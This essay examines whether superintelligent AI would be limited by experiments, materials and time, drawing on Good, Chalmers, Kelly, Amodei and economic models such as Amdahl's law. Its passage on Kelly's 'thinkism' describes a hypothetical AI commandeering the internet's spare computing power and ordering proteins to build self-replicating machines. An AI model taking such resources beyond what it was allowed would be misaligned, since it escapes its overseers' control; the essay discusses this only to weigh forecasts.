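# Whether intelligence is limited by resources: what more or better minds can achieve

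## The question and the terms it needs

People who study artificial intelligence disagree about how much a very capable AI system could achieve, and how quickly. Some expect a system far more intelligent than any person to transform the world, or to endanger it, within a few years of its arrival. Others expect slower and less even change. They point out that solving a problem usually takes more than thought, such as finding materials, running experiments, raising money, waiting for results and getting permission. Parts of the question are older than AI. Economists have asked for decades whether a larger population invents faster because it has more people to come up with ideas.

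Both positions appear in an online exchange. In *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, Expertium, a writer on the forum LessWrong, recalls a commenter on Scott Alexander's blog who held that a superintelligent AI could not do anything too weird, since "intelligence is not magic". Expertium agrees that no mind can override a law of nature, but argues that people call a feat magical long before it comes near that limit, and that some people already do things most of us would have called impossible. One of Expertium's examples is Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, who ran a drug empire while in prison. Several readers objected that Guzmán had money and connections before he got there, and one quoted an account in which his brother ran the business and associates brought in suitcases of cash for bribes. This disagreement, like the wider dispute, is about how much of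 an achievement to credit to intelligence and how much to resources.

### Possible, fast, or enough

The claim that "intelligence is not magic" can answer any of three questions, which people often confuse: what is physically possible, how fast anyone can do it, and how much is enough to matter.

People disagree less about what is physically possible than the slogan suggests. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". They list limits on it, including the speed of light and the fact that the physical world runs in real time. But they admit that the list does not easily show whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a full human brain, or restore the pre-industrial climate. People can therefore agree that limits exist without knowing how much a superintelligence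 could achieve within them.

Speed is a separate question from possibility, since something possible may still take a century. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a loose timescale for each step of his case for superintelligence. He puts human-level AI within centuries and each later step within decades, though he notes that some people would say days. The same steps would lead to a very different world if they took days rather than decades. One of Expertium's readers had little doubt that dangerous AI was possible in principle and wanted to know how long it would take and what it would cost. Genewein and colleagues describe the pace as depending on two growth rates, because AI adds research effort while each further advance in a field tends to require more effort than the last. Even a modest gap between these rates decides the outcome in the long run, but the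 gap is hard to measure early on.

How much is enough depends on what one fears or hopes for. Another of Expertium's examples is the artist Stephen Wiltshire, who drew New York in detail after twenty minutes in a helicopter. A reader replied that a camera does the same job, so a machine with Wiltshire's gift would gain little from it. But modest abilities can matter a great deal if they become cheap. Genewein and colleagues think that wide, inexpensive access to what AI systems can already do would automate mental work on a large scale, even if the best systems stopped improving.

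Both camps make the mistake of treating an answer to one question as an answer to another. Some people conclude that AI will change little because no mind can break the laws of physics. They are using a fact about what is possible to answer the question of how much is enough. Others conclude that a superintelligence would soon find a cure for ageing because no law of physics forbids one. They are treating a claim about possibility as a claim about speed.

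### Intelligence and superintelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007) compared many definitions of intelligence in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*. They found that the definitions usually describe intelligence as a property of an agent interacting with its surroundings, relate it to success at some goal, and make it depend on how well the agent adapts to different goals and surroundings. They summarize these features as "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." A slightly narrower definition suits the present debate better, because an agent can find the right action and still lack the means to carry it out. On this definition, intelligence is the ability to *find* actions that achieve goals across many kinds of task.

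Legg and Hutter also gave their definition a mathematical form, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every task μ that a computer could in principle simulate. V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect to collect on that task, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Every task counts, in other words, and simple tasks count for more. Nobody can actually calculate the score, because no general procedure exists for finding the shortest program. Its use is conceptual. It treats intelligence as a matter of degree, with no special mark on the scale at the human level.

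Some of the definitions of intelligence that Legg and Hutter collected refer to limited resources. One describes intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, and another as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. *Universal Intelligence* rejects such additions as "either superfluous, or wrong". A practical reason to agree here is that intelligence and resources must be separate before we can hold resources fixed, improve the thinking, and see how much more gets done. That gain is called the returns to intelligence, and the two camps disagree mostly about its size.

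The breadth of the definition matters as well. Expertium counts persuasion as a form of intelligence, along with skill at navigating a network of people, many of them enemies. Some readers thought this stretched the word. Both had a point, and I think the problem is general. If intelligence includes whatever helps a person succeed, it can achieve nearly anything by definition, and if it includes only solving puzzles on paper, it can achieve very little. Chalmers openly makes a related assumption, that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. He treats speed as separate, so a mind running twice as fast is not for that reason more intelligent.

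A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best people, or large groups of experts, at nearly all mental work. Definitions differ on which of these is the standard. Chalmers compares it with individuals and requires it to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Genewein and colleagues compare it with organisations. For them, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so perhaps ten times faster. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, does not qualify because it is skilled in only one field. A single superintelligence may consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

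The experts in that comparison have only the technology of 2010. Genewein and colleagues set this limit because tools make people more capable, so the human standard would otherwise keep rising as technology improves. Without a cut-off date, the experts could in theory pass any test by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem.

### A brilliant engineer without a workshop

Resources are what a mind needs besides thought in order to act: energy, materials, machines, computing power, data, money, time and other people's cooperation. Thought and resources depend on each other.

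Suppose a brilliant engineer wants to build a water pump but has only a table, a pencil and some paper. She can work out the size of the cylinder and the shape of the valves, and she will avoid mistakes that would delay a beginner by weeks. But she ends up with a drawing, not a working pump. She also does not know whether the seal will leak, because that depends on the exact rubber and metal finish, and she has neither to test. Someone who owns a well-stocked workshop but has no idea how pumps work has everything she lacks, but will probably produce scrap.

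Between these extremes, ability and resources can partly replace each other. A better engineer needs fewer prototypes, and she can make do with a bicycle pump and a length of garden hose where someone else would order parts. A worse engineer with a bigger budget can try twenty designs and keep the one that works. The better engineer can also use her ability to get resources. She may persuade a neighbour to lend her a lathe, or sell a drawing and buy one. But some steps take just as long however clever she is. If the glue takes a day to set and everything else goes quickly, the setting time largely determines when the pump is ready. The slowest necessary step is called a bottleneck.

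Depending on what they expect of AI, readers of the story notice either that she has no lathe or how soon she would have one.

The engineer can build a pump in the sense that she has the skill, but she can't actually build one without metal. Chalmers discusses this ambiguity in a footnote. Circumstances can prevent a capacity from showing itself, or they can mean that the capacity was never there, and he allows that one might class a lack of resources either way. He says this will not matter much for his purposes, but it matters a good deal for the question of what a superintelligence could do. A statement that some AI system "can" cure a disease or build a weapon is incomplete unless it specifies what the system has to work with.

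### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Several views in this debate reply to one short argument by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit this condition. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and thought human survival depended on building one early.

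The explosion comes from repetition, which Good left implicit. Toby Ord spells it out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). One AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at creating successors. In Chalmers's version of the argument, the premises are that there will be human-level AI, then AI beyond the most intelligent human, then superintelligence, unless something such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way.

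Chalmers also distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", in which the machines get faster but not smarter. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and AI systems running on those computers do the work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

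One can use such a model without believing in the infinity it predicts. Chalmers says that physics would stop the process somewhere, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field thinks otherwise. For Ord, the open question is how much of the growth the model describes accurately before it fails. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) rejects the growth assumptions themselves as scientifically implausible.

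Good's argument is about design, and the engineer's drawing was a design too. Some improvements to AI need little more than a design, such as a more efficient training method that runs on existing computers, while others, such as a new kind of chip, also need a factory.

### How many people there are

People who doubt an intelligence explosion often point out that the world already holds billions of general intelligences and gains millions more every month. The latest United Nations population figures are in *World Population Prospects 2024*, whose values for 2026 are projections. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) reproduces them and gives 8.30 billion people on 1 July 2026, with a growth rate of 0.83% a year. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2026) gives the births and deaths behind that rate, and the monthly and per-second values below come from dividing those figures.

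| World, 2026 | Per year | Per month | Per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births | 132.5 million | 11.0 million | 4.2 |
| Deaths | 63.6 million | 5.3 million | 2.0 |
| Net growth | 68.9 million | 5.7 million | 2.2 |

Net growth is the number of births minus the number of deaths, and only it measures how much larger the population has become. The French demographic institute INED's table *All countries* gives 16.0 births and 7.7 deaths for every thousand people alive this year, which leaves 8.3 more people. Roughly half of all births therefore replace people who died. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, do the same subtraction with the figures for 2025 and get net growth of 69 million people.

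Births can stay high even while the population shrinks. The UN projects about 118.2 million births in 2084, nearly four a second and not far below today's number, but 118.6 million deaths. The growth rate peaked in 1963 at 2.28%, the yearly addition to the population in 1990 at 93.7 million people, and births in 2012 at 146 million.

Neither number is a count of working minds. A child born this year will need about two decades of food, care and schooling before joining a laboratory or an engineering firm, and many of the people who die have a lifetime's experience that is lost with them.

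## The view that minds are plentiful and resources are scarce

Some people argue that general intelligence is already common, because there are eight billion people, and that making more of it would therefore change little. *Artificial general intelligence is here, and it's useless* (George3d6, 2019), a LessWrong post by a programmer who works on machine learning, makes this argument more bluntly than most. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do the whole range of mental work people do. LessWrong readers voted the post down to a score of minus eight, but some also answered it in detail.

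### Billions of minds for hire

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every human being is a general intelligence. People can do most mental tasks that anyone can define clearly, and they can also learn new skills, teach each other and have children.
2. About 7.7 billion of them existed in 2019.
3. They are cheap. Most will work for less than two dollars an hour, and keeping one in good condition costs between five and fifty dollars a day, much less than running the servers that train a complex AI model.
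4. Nobody complains about a severe shortage of them. Few people, asked what would greatly improve the future, would answer "much higher birth rates".
5. So seventy billion people would not be much better than seven billion.
6. Artificial minds would be more of the same, so they would not help much either.

George3d6 ends the argument by asking why we should assume that artificial brains would help if adding brains helps so little. George3d6 also argues that if the world were short of mental work, its price should be soaring, and hundreds of millions of people with ordinary brains should not have trouble finding a job.

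George3d6 expects the objection that quality matters more than numbers, since a few dozen copies of the mathematician John von Neumann might add far more than a few million average minds, but doubts that anyone could recognise such a mind in a machine. IQ tests were built for people, and the highest scorers often achieve nothing remarkable. An AI could prove itself only by acting in the real world, with resources that someone would first have to give it.

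In the comments, George3d6 made a more modest claim. The count of existing minds was meant to show that nothing guarantees AGI will be useful, and that the way human minds add up gives some reason to doubt it will be. It was not meant to prove anything on its own.

### What the readers answered

One reader, replying to the post point by point, first argued that many tasks are easy to define but beyond nearly everyone, such as making a two-hour film that will earn ten million dollars this summer, or picking which of a thousand stocks will rise most over the next year. A superintelligence would by definition be good at such tasks, so the number of people who are bad at them does not measure what it would add.

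The reader accepted that ten times as many brains would not do ten times as much, but insisted that they would do significantly more. Artificial minds could also be more intelligent than people, but the reader thought that being faster, cheaper and better at working in teams would make AGI "world-shakingly powerful even if it was no smarter than me". Another reader, commenting on a later post by George3d6, gave an example of better coordination. This reader argued that staff in a large company put much of their effort into their own careers rather than the company's aims, and that an AI that replaced all of the management could put that effort to use.

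Another objection in the point-by-point reply is that the argument proves too much. George3d6 expects machine learning to bring tremendous progress in the coming decades. But machine learning also supplies mental work to a world that already has billions of minds, and it needs materials and time before its results reach anyone. If those facts make AGI useless, they should make machine learning useless too. George3d6 largely accepted this and answered that the disagreement was about how much progress AI would bring. He expected some significant amount, while believers in AGI expect a hundred million times as much. That position is much easier to defend than the post's title, and it leaves open nearly everything between those two amounts.

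The same reasoning would have failed for muscle power. Europe in 1700 had millions of horses for hire, and few people would have named more horses as the way to a better future. Steam engines first did work that horses also did, such as pumping water out of mines, and they went on to do things no number of horses could. People's indifference to having more of a familiar thing says little about a substitute with a different price and different abilities. (The engines did need coal and iron, which George3d6 could fairly point out.)

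### One more mind and all minds

The argument from birth rates to the value of intelligence confuses the value of an additional mind with the value of all minds together. Economists usually explain the difference with water. Another glass is worth almost nothing to someone who lives beside a river, although they would die without any water. Prices depend on the value of the additional glass. Wages likewise depend on what one more worker would add, so they can be low even if the total value of all workers is enormous.

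A small model makes this concrete. Let Y be what a society produces, N its number of minds and R its stock of resources, and suppose that

Y = √(N · R)

If R stays at 1, a hundred minds produce 10 units, and one more mind adds about 0.05. A thousand minds produce 31.6 units, and one more adds about 0.016. Having ten times as many minds more than triples production but cuts the value of an additional mind by about two-thirds. Someone who looked only at wages in this society would conclude that it already had too many minds. This is why the reader who answered the post saw no contradiction between low wages and large gains from a bigger population.

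The model may also explain why higher birth rates sound unattractive. Production per mind falls from 0.1 to about 0.03, and people have to live on their share. Someone who would not want a population of seventy billion may be thinking about food and housing, and may have no view on how many discoveries the extra people would make. Some countries do complain of a shortage of people. South Korea and Hungary, among others, spend heavily to encourage births, though their governments worry more about workers and pensions than about inventions.

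None of this refutes George3d6, because the square root is only a convenient choice. Suppose instead that

Y = N^0.1 · R^0.9

Under this formula, ten times as many minds raise production by only 26 per cent. Doubling the number of minds adds 7 per cent, while doubling the resources adds 87 per cent. If production worked this way, the post would be nearly right. Both sides agree that adding minds helps less than proportionally, which is true of both formulas. They disagree about the exponent, which cannot be worked out from intuitions about birth rates.

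### The same worker in another country

The two-dollar wage depends on where people live as well as on what they can do. *The Place Premium*, a 2008 study by the economists Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett, measured how much location matters. It used records of more than two million wage earners in 43 countries to compare workers inside the United States with similar workers outside it. The workers compared had the same country of birth, country of education, years of schooling, work experience and sex, and either both lived in urban areas or both lived in rural ones. For example, the study compared men who grew up and went to school in Nigeria and now work in the US with men of the same background who stayed in Nigeria.

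People who emigrate may be more ambitious or more able than people who stay, in ways that such records don't show. Clemens and colleagues therefore used five independent methods to correct for these hidden differences, and the remaining gaps in earnings were very large. Clemens reports that a Nigerian man in the US earns about eight times as much as he would in Nigeria, and that the gaps caused by barriers to migration are much larger than those associated with discrimination within countries.

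This is the best evidence for George3d6's side. Moving changes everything around the man, including the machines he works with, the reliability of the electricity, the firm that employs him and the courts that enforce its contracts, but it doesn't make him eight times as able. If he can earn eight times as much in better surroundings, then something other than his mind was holding him back in the poorer place. Part of the gap comes from richer customers rather than better tools, but a person can't produce rich customers by thinking either. A barber from Lagos, for example, may cut no more hair per hour in Houston and still earn far more because his customers have higher incomes.

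The finding weakens the argument based on the count of 7.7 billion minds. If most people live where they cannot use much of their ability, then the world has never seen what billions of well-equipped minds would achieve, and the modest results so far are weak evidence about it. Immigration rules also keep the Nigerian worker from the American firm, but they do not apply to AI systems. A firm that buys AI labour puts it to work with the firm's own machines, data and customers on the first day. So the evidence on migrants supports the claim that resources matter a great deal, but it does not show that AI systems would be as short of them as most people are.

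### Tools that need earlier tools

George3d6's second argument does not depend on how many minds there are. Civilisation advances by using existing tools to build better ones. People in the Bronze Age could not make steel because they lacked the means to reach the right temperature, judge the mixture of iron and carbon, mine enough ore, or trade over the necessary distances, not because they were too stupid to work it out. Steel became possible after bronze tools helped them find and mine iron, build ships and make better furnaces. Similarly, a better battery or radio telescope today has to wait for factories to build the machines that make the equipment it needs. George3d6 writes that a superintelligence would "most certainly" help, but that it would face the same delays and compete for materials with people who want to use them for something else.

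The point-by-point reply to this was "a bit of both, presumably", which seems right for steel. A simple furnace turns ore into workable iron at roughly 1,200 °C, not far above the 1,085 °C at which copper melts. Iron ore is also much more common than tin, which bronze requires and which traders carried over long distances. So Bronze Age smiths were closer to having the materials than George3d6 suggests. Much of what they lacked was know-how, such as how to feed the fire, how long to wait, and how to hammer the slag out of the spongy lump of iron. Another reader made the same point more generally. Some people can walk naked into a jungle and come out days later with clothes, weapons and a basket of food, while most of us could not because we lack their technique.

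But people got this know-how through trial and error. Generations of smiths used up ore and charcoal this way, and nobody knows how many of those trials a much more intelligent smith could have skipped. The engineer with her table and pencil had the same difficulty with her pump's seal.

The post's other example is the physicist Max Planck, whose work began quantum theory. If Planck had been born among Neolithic hunter-gatherers, he might have become a clever hunter or a shaman, but he could not have made his discoveries. This is surely true, because he found his 1900 formula for the radiation of hot bodies by fitting precise measurements that Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum had just made in Berlin.

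The example of Planck's imaginary childhood compares a gifted person without tools to the same person with them, and shows that the tools were necessary. Its implications for AI are less clear, because an AI system built now starts with the laboratories, factories and libraries of the twenty-first century. The example does not show how much further a better mind could go with those.

### Discoveries that several people made

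George3d6 also uses Planck to argue that no individual mind matters very much. Without him, someone else would have discovered quantum mechanics a few years later. As evidence, the post cites discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. The many examples include calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both worked out in the seventeenth century, and natural selection, which Darwin and Wallace both arrived at. In 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day.

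Simultaneous independent discoveries make sense if a discovery becomes reachable once the right instruments and earlier results exist, and if enough capable people are looking by then. They are hard to explain if discoveries depend on the rare birth of a genius. To that extent they support the view that resources determine how fast discoveries are made. They also show one way additional minds can be wasted, since inventing the telephone a second time adds little.

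Yet the number of people matters even when any one of them is replaceable. Suppose a discovery has become reachable and ten physicists, including Planck, are looking for it independently. Each alone would need fifty years on average, with the same chance of success at every moment. Together they need 50/10 = 5 years on average. Losing Planck hardly matters, because the remaining nine need 50/9 years, or about five years and seven months. With a hundred physicists, the average falls to six months. The calculation assumes that the instruments are ready. If everyone is waiting for a measurement, adding physicists doesn't shorten that wait.

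Some discoveries required no new instruments. Gregor Mendel worked out the basic rules of heredity by crossing pea plants and counting the offspring, and published the result in 1866. Hardly anyone took notice until 1900, when Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns independently reached the same rules. The discovery did not depend on Mendel, which seems to support George3d6's view, but gardeners had already grown peas for thousands of years. For most of that time, nobody had both the right question and the patience to count, and after Mendel published, it took another thirty-four years for readers to see why his result mattered.

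### A more general case against intelligence

About two years later, George3d6 conceded in another post that a perfect mind could improve supply chains and data analysis, but wrote that the next advance in physics might still depend on waiting four days for a shipment of the metal niobium, and then until next month for the money to buy more. One reader compared this to Amdahl's law, a rule about computers. If a fraction x of a job cannot go faster, speeding up everything else without limit makes the whole job at most 1/x times as fast. If a quarter of scientific work is something other than thinking, infinitely fast thought would make science four times as fast. People who expect much more usually reply that we overestimate x because we underestimate how many experiments really good thinking could make unnecessary.

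The later post also argues from history. The human brain has hardly changed since Aristotle, but the industrial revolution did not begin in Athens or Rome. George3d6 concludes that something other than intelligence made the difference, probably wealth, population and a world in which trade was more profitable than war. This is persuasive as an explanation of why Rome and England differed, since something that stayed the same cannot explain different results. But because brains hardly changed, the comparison cannot show what would happen if they did.

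George3d6 finds more recent evidence in hiring. Companies that profit from science spend most of their hiring budgets on laboratory staff, sales, marketing and trials, while the best programmers and mathematicians go to technology firms that work on advertising and logistics. If drug development lacked good thinkers, drug companies should be outbidding the technology firms for them. A reader objected that salaries reflect how much revenue a slightly better employee brings to the firm. An advertising company can apply a small improvement to a billion users, so it can pay a great deal for such an employee. The pattern does suggest that drug companies see little profit in slightly better thinkers under present conditions, which is again evidence about the value of an additional mind.

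Another reader thought that George3d6 paid too much attention to new science. The reader argued that existing knowledge combined with AGI could give the whole world the living standards of rich countries and free people from having to work. This would require no new discoveries, only a vast amount of competent labour. But it would also require building a vast number of houses, power stations and robots.

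George3d6 did not claim to be sure of any of this, and wrote of holding the position with no more than "minute confidence".

### Hiring a person instead of a machine

The 2019 post ends with advice for businesses that think they need AGI: hire one of the three billion people in South East Asia for a few dollars an hour. The region has about 700 million inhabitants, not three billion. George3d6 added that Amazon already did something like this for its voice assistant Alexa, because human labour was somewhat cheaper than machine learning.

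Machines can now do a great deal of mental work more cheaply than people can. Suppose a person writes a thousand words an hour for two dollars. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, cost 60 cents per million tokens of output, a token being a word or a piece of one. A thousand English words are about 1,300 tokens, so the model produced them for less than a tenth of a cent, roughly 1/2,500 of the person's price. Stronger models cost far more when they work for hours on a hard problem, and someone may have to check their output. But AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which no machine could do at any price in 2019.

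People are still cheaper for much work that needs hands, such as cleaning a hotel room or caring for a patient. AI companies also pay many people to write examples and grade their models' answers. So the advice to hire a human is now bad for some tasks but still sensible for others, and which tasks fall into each group keeps changing.

The fall in price weakens the argument from existing minds more than the argument about tools. An employer who would not pay two dollars for a document summary may well pay a tenth of a cent, so there can still be a great deal of use for cheaper minds even when plenty of people are for hire. A drug company can now get a summary of the research literature for very little, but it still has to wait for the patients in its trial.

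## The view that thinking cannot replace experiments and materials

Drug trials are slow for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, used this observation in *Thinkism* (2008) to argue against the singularity, the idea that self-improving AI will bring progress too fast for anyone to foresee what follows. He coined the word thinkism for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly guessed that "not much" would happen the day after a superhuman AI appeared. He was arguing against a scenario in which the AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out how artificial proteins fold a few hours later, and orders some from a dozen laboratories. Two days later a courier delivers the proteins, which assemble themselves into a tiny machine that can build better machines.

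### Ageing and fusion

Kelly's best example is ageing. Nobody could work out how cells age by reading all the scientific literature, he argues, because the answer is not in it. Someone has to run experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years because cells metabolise at their own pace. This argument is strong when each experiment depends on the result of the last. A laboratory mouse lives for two or three years, so if researchers must see how long one group survives before they can plan the next study, five rounds will take more than a decade.

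Fusion is a weaker example. Kelly writes that no AI could think over every past fission experiment and have working fusion within a day. That is surely true, if only because someone has to build the reactor. But physicists already know the basic equations for the hot gas inside a reactor. Much of their difficulty is in calculating how the gas will behave, and better calculations could let them build fewer test machines.

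Kelly hopes that AI will help discovery to be "significantly accelerated", and he expects a superhuman AI to ask questions no human would ask. He rejects only the idea of instant discoveries in the first hour, day or year. His later post *The Thinkism Fallacy* says that intelligence needs imagination, intuition and perseverance as well as data and experience, and suggests that people could supply them. This weakens his case, because data have to come from the world, but imagination and perseverance are abilities of a mind, and the argument about experiments does not show that a machine must lack them.

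### Five limits on a country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, accepts most of Kelly's premises and still makes a dramatic forecast. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines an AI system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. The copies have no bodies, but they can order materials, control laboratory robots and tell people which experiments to run. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what would hold it back. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and science may gain little from more intelligence once something else has run out. He lists five limits:

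1. The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells grow no faster for a clever biologist, and many experiments have to follow one another.
2. Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
3. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
4. People impose constraints, through laws, habits and fears. Amodei thinks these have held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
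5. Physical laws set limits, such as the speed of light.

Only the last of these is absolute. In the long run, Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around most of the others, for instance by inventing a cell-culture test to replace one in live animals, or by helping to build a bigger particle accelerator. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thought him too cautious, and asked how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks were unavoidable. But Amodei's caution is mostly about how long it would take to get around them. He is similarly cautious about the intelligence explosion, writing that AI will probably help to build better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because the other limits will increasingly determine the speed of progress.

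He guesses that 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine would take 5 to 10 years. He argues that most progress in the field comes from a few powerful new methods, perhaps one a year, and that the same researchers often discover several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. He also thinks many of the discoveries could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

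The history of CRISPR supports Amodei less than this suggests. In 1987, Japanese researchers reported an unexplained pattern of repeated DNA. Others guessed its purpose only in 2005, when they matched the stretches between the repeats to the DNA of viruses. Few of those viral sequences had been available in 1987, so biologists were short of data for part of the 25 years.

Kelly and Amodei disagree more about the decade after such an AI arrives than about its immediate effects. Kelly gives no figure for the speed-up, but he tells readers not to worry about the singularity in their lifetimes, and he expects a cure for ageing to need many generations of experiments on living organisms. Amodei thinks 5 to 10 years might be enough to double the human lifespan. He hopes for biomarkers, such as a blood test that quickly shows whether a treatment slows ageing, so that researchers don't have to wait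 for subjects to die. A reliable biomarker would remove much of the delay that Kelly's argument depends on. But researchers can trust a biomarker only after checking it against actual lifespans, and Amodei concedes in a footnote that we might double the human lifespan within the decade and not yet know it.

Amodei's argument is stronger for clinical trials. He argues that trials are slow in large part because they have to measure the effects of drugs that barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works ten times as well needs about a hundredth as many. Covid vaccines, which worked very well, were approved in nine months. But a trial that has to show that a treatment prevents dementia for ten years takes ten years, however many people it enrols.

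### The arithmetic of the slowest part

Amdahl's law, which one of George3d6's readers brought up, puts numbers on this argument, even when thinking gets faster by only a limited amount. If a share s of a job cannot speed up and the rest runs k times as fast, the first part still takes s of the original time and the rest takes (1 − s)/k. The whole job then runs

1/(s + (1 − s)/k)

times as fast. As k grows, this approaches the limit of 1/s.

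| Share that cannot speed up | Rest 10 times as fast | Rest 100 times as fast | Rest 1,000 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |

If faster thinking cannot shorten 30 per cent of a ten-year project, the project takes at least three years, and thinking ten times as fast brings most of the possible gain. If that share is 1 per cent, the minimum is about five weeks, and going from a hundred times as fast to a thousand still nearly halves the time. Two people who agree about what an AI system can do could therefore make forecasts that differ by a factor of thirty, if one assumes a share of 30 per cent and the other assumes 1 per cent.

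Amodei's tenfold speed-up implies that at most 10 per cent of research time cannot be shortened by greater intelligence, but a single ratio does not capture his view. He is "very skeptical" of 100 years of progress in one year, yet open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is at least as large a speed-up. The two opinions are consistent if each chain of experiments takes a minimum time, regardless of how much research is done in total. Suppose every new method needs three years of successive tests, however good the researchers are. No new method could then be completed within one year, but a thousand could be tested at the same time and completed in three.

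Amdahl's law is arithmetic and cannot say how large s is, or how much of it better thinking could remove.

### An economy short of physical work

A whole economy can also be limited by its slowest part. In *Intelligence saturation*, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording gives the example of a baseball player with an infinitely good brain, who would still miss some balls because an arm can only move so fast. Kording and Marinescu (2025) turn this idea into an economic model in *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*. They divide the economy into intelligence work, which people can do remotely, and physical work, which needs bodies, machines or someone in the room. AI can expand intelligence work very quickly. Kording notes that the price of language models' output halves about every six months, and nothing similar is happening to assembly lines.

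The model combines the two with a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution function. A simple version with equal weights is

Y = (½ · I^ρ + ½ · P^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is total production, I is intelligence work, P is physical work, and ρ determines how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually express this ease as the elasticity σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Below 1, the two kinds of work need each other, and above 1, either can largely stand in for the other. The table holds physical work at 1 and increases intelligence work. Its elasticities are only examples.

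| Elasticity σ | I = 10 | I = 100 | I = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | none |

The first row is Amdahl's law again, with half of the work unable to speed up. Once intelligence is abundant in such an economy, production grows only as fast as physical work does. The second row is the square-root formula for minds and resources, in which gains shrink but never stop. The levelling off therefore follows from assuming an elasticity below 1, and the model is not evidence that the real elasticity is that low. Kording acknowledges that everything depends on this number and that nobody is measuring it. His evidence for a low value comes from cases such as remote schooling during the pandemic, when pupils learned less without a teacher in the room. For the values that he and Marinescu consider most realistic,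 the result is somewhere between a singularity and a minor change.

One of Kording's readers objected that poor software may be the main thing limiting robots. If so, AI would also expand physical work and thereby raise the ceiling. This seems the most serious objection to the model, though someone still has to manufacture the robots.

### A perfect chooser of experiments

Better thinking also helps scientists to choose which experiments to run. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, estimates how much time this could save. In Luuk's model, a scientist faces a pool of hypotheses, and a share r of them would turn out to be useful. A rating β between 0 and 1 measures how well the scientist chooses. With probability β the scientist picks the best hypothesis in the pool, and otherwise picks one at random. The chance that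 a test succeeds is therefore

π = β + (1 − β) · r

and dividing one scientist's π by another's gives the speed-up.

Suppose 5 per cent of the hypotheses are useful. In a hundred tests, an ordinary chooser with β = 0.1 picks well ten times and guesses ninety times, and about 4.5 of the guesses succeed. A perfect chooser, with β = 1, gets the same 14.5 successes from 14.5 tests, so it is 100/14.5 = 6.9 times as fast. If useful hypotheses are rarer, fewer guesses succeed and the speed-up approaches its limit of 10. If half of the hypotheses are useful, the speed-up is only 1.8, because half of the guesses succeed.

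Luuk also ran a simulation in which 100 hypotheses were possibly useful, 900 were certainly useless, and some could be tested only after others were confirmed. A scientist who chose perfectly took 9.4 units of time to finish in a digital domain, such as finding flaws in software, and 902 units in a physical one. Luuk concludes that experiments set a minimum time for progress, no matter how intelligent the scientist is.

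The perfect chooser took 9.4 units of time in the digital domain and 902 in the physical one, mostly because Luuk assumed that one test takes 1 unit in the digital domain and 100 in the physical one. It ran about nine tests in each. Intelligence helped about equally in both domains. The chooser rated 0.1 took 90.3 units in the digital domain and 8,753 in the physical one, nearly ten times as long as the perfect chooser in each case. If a physical test takes a month, perfect choice cuts the total from more than seven years to nine months.

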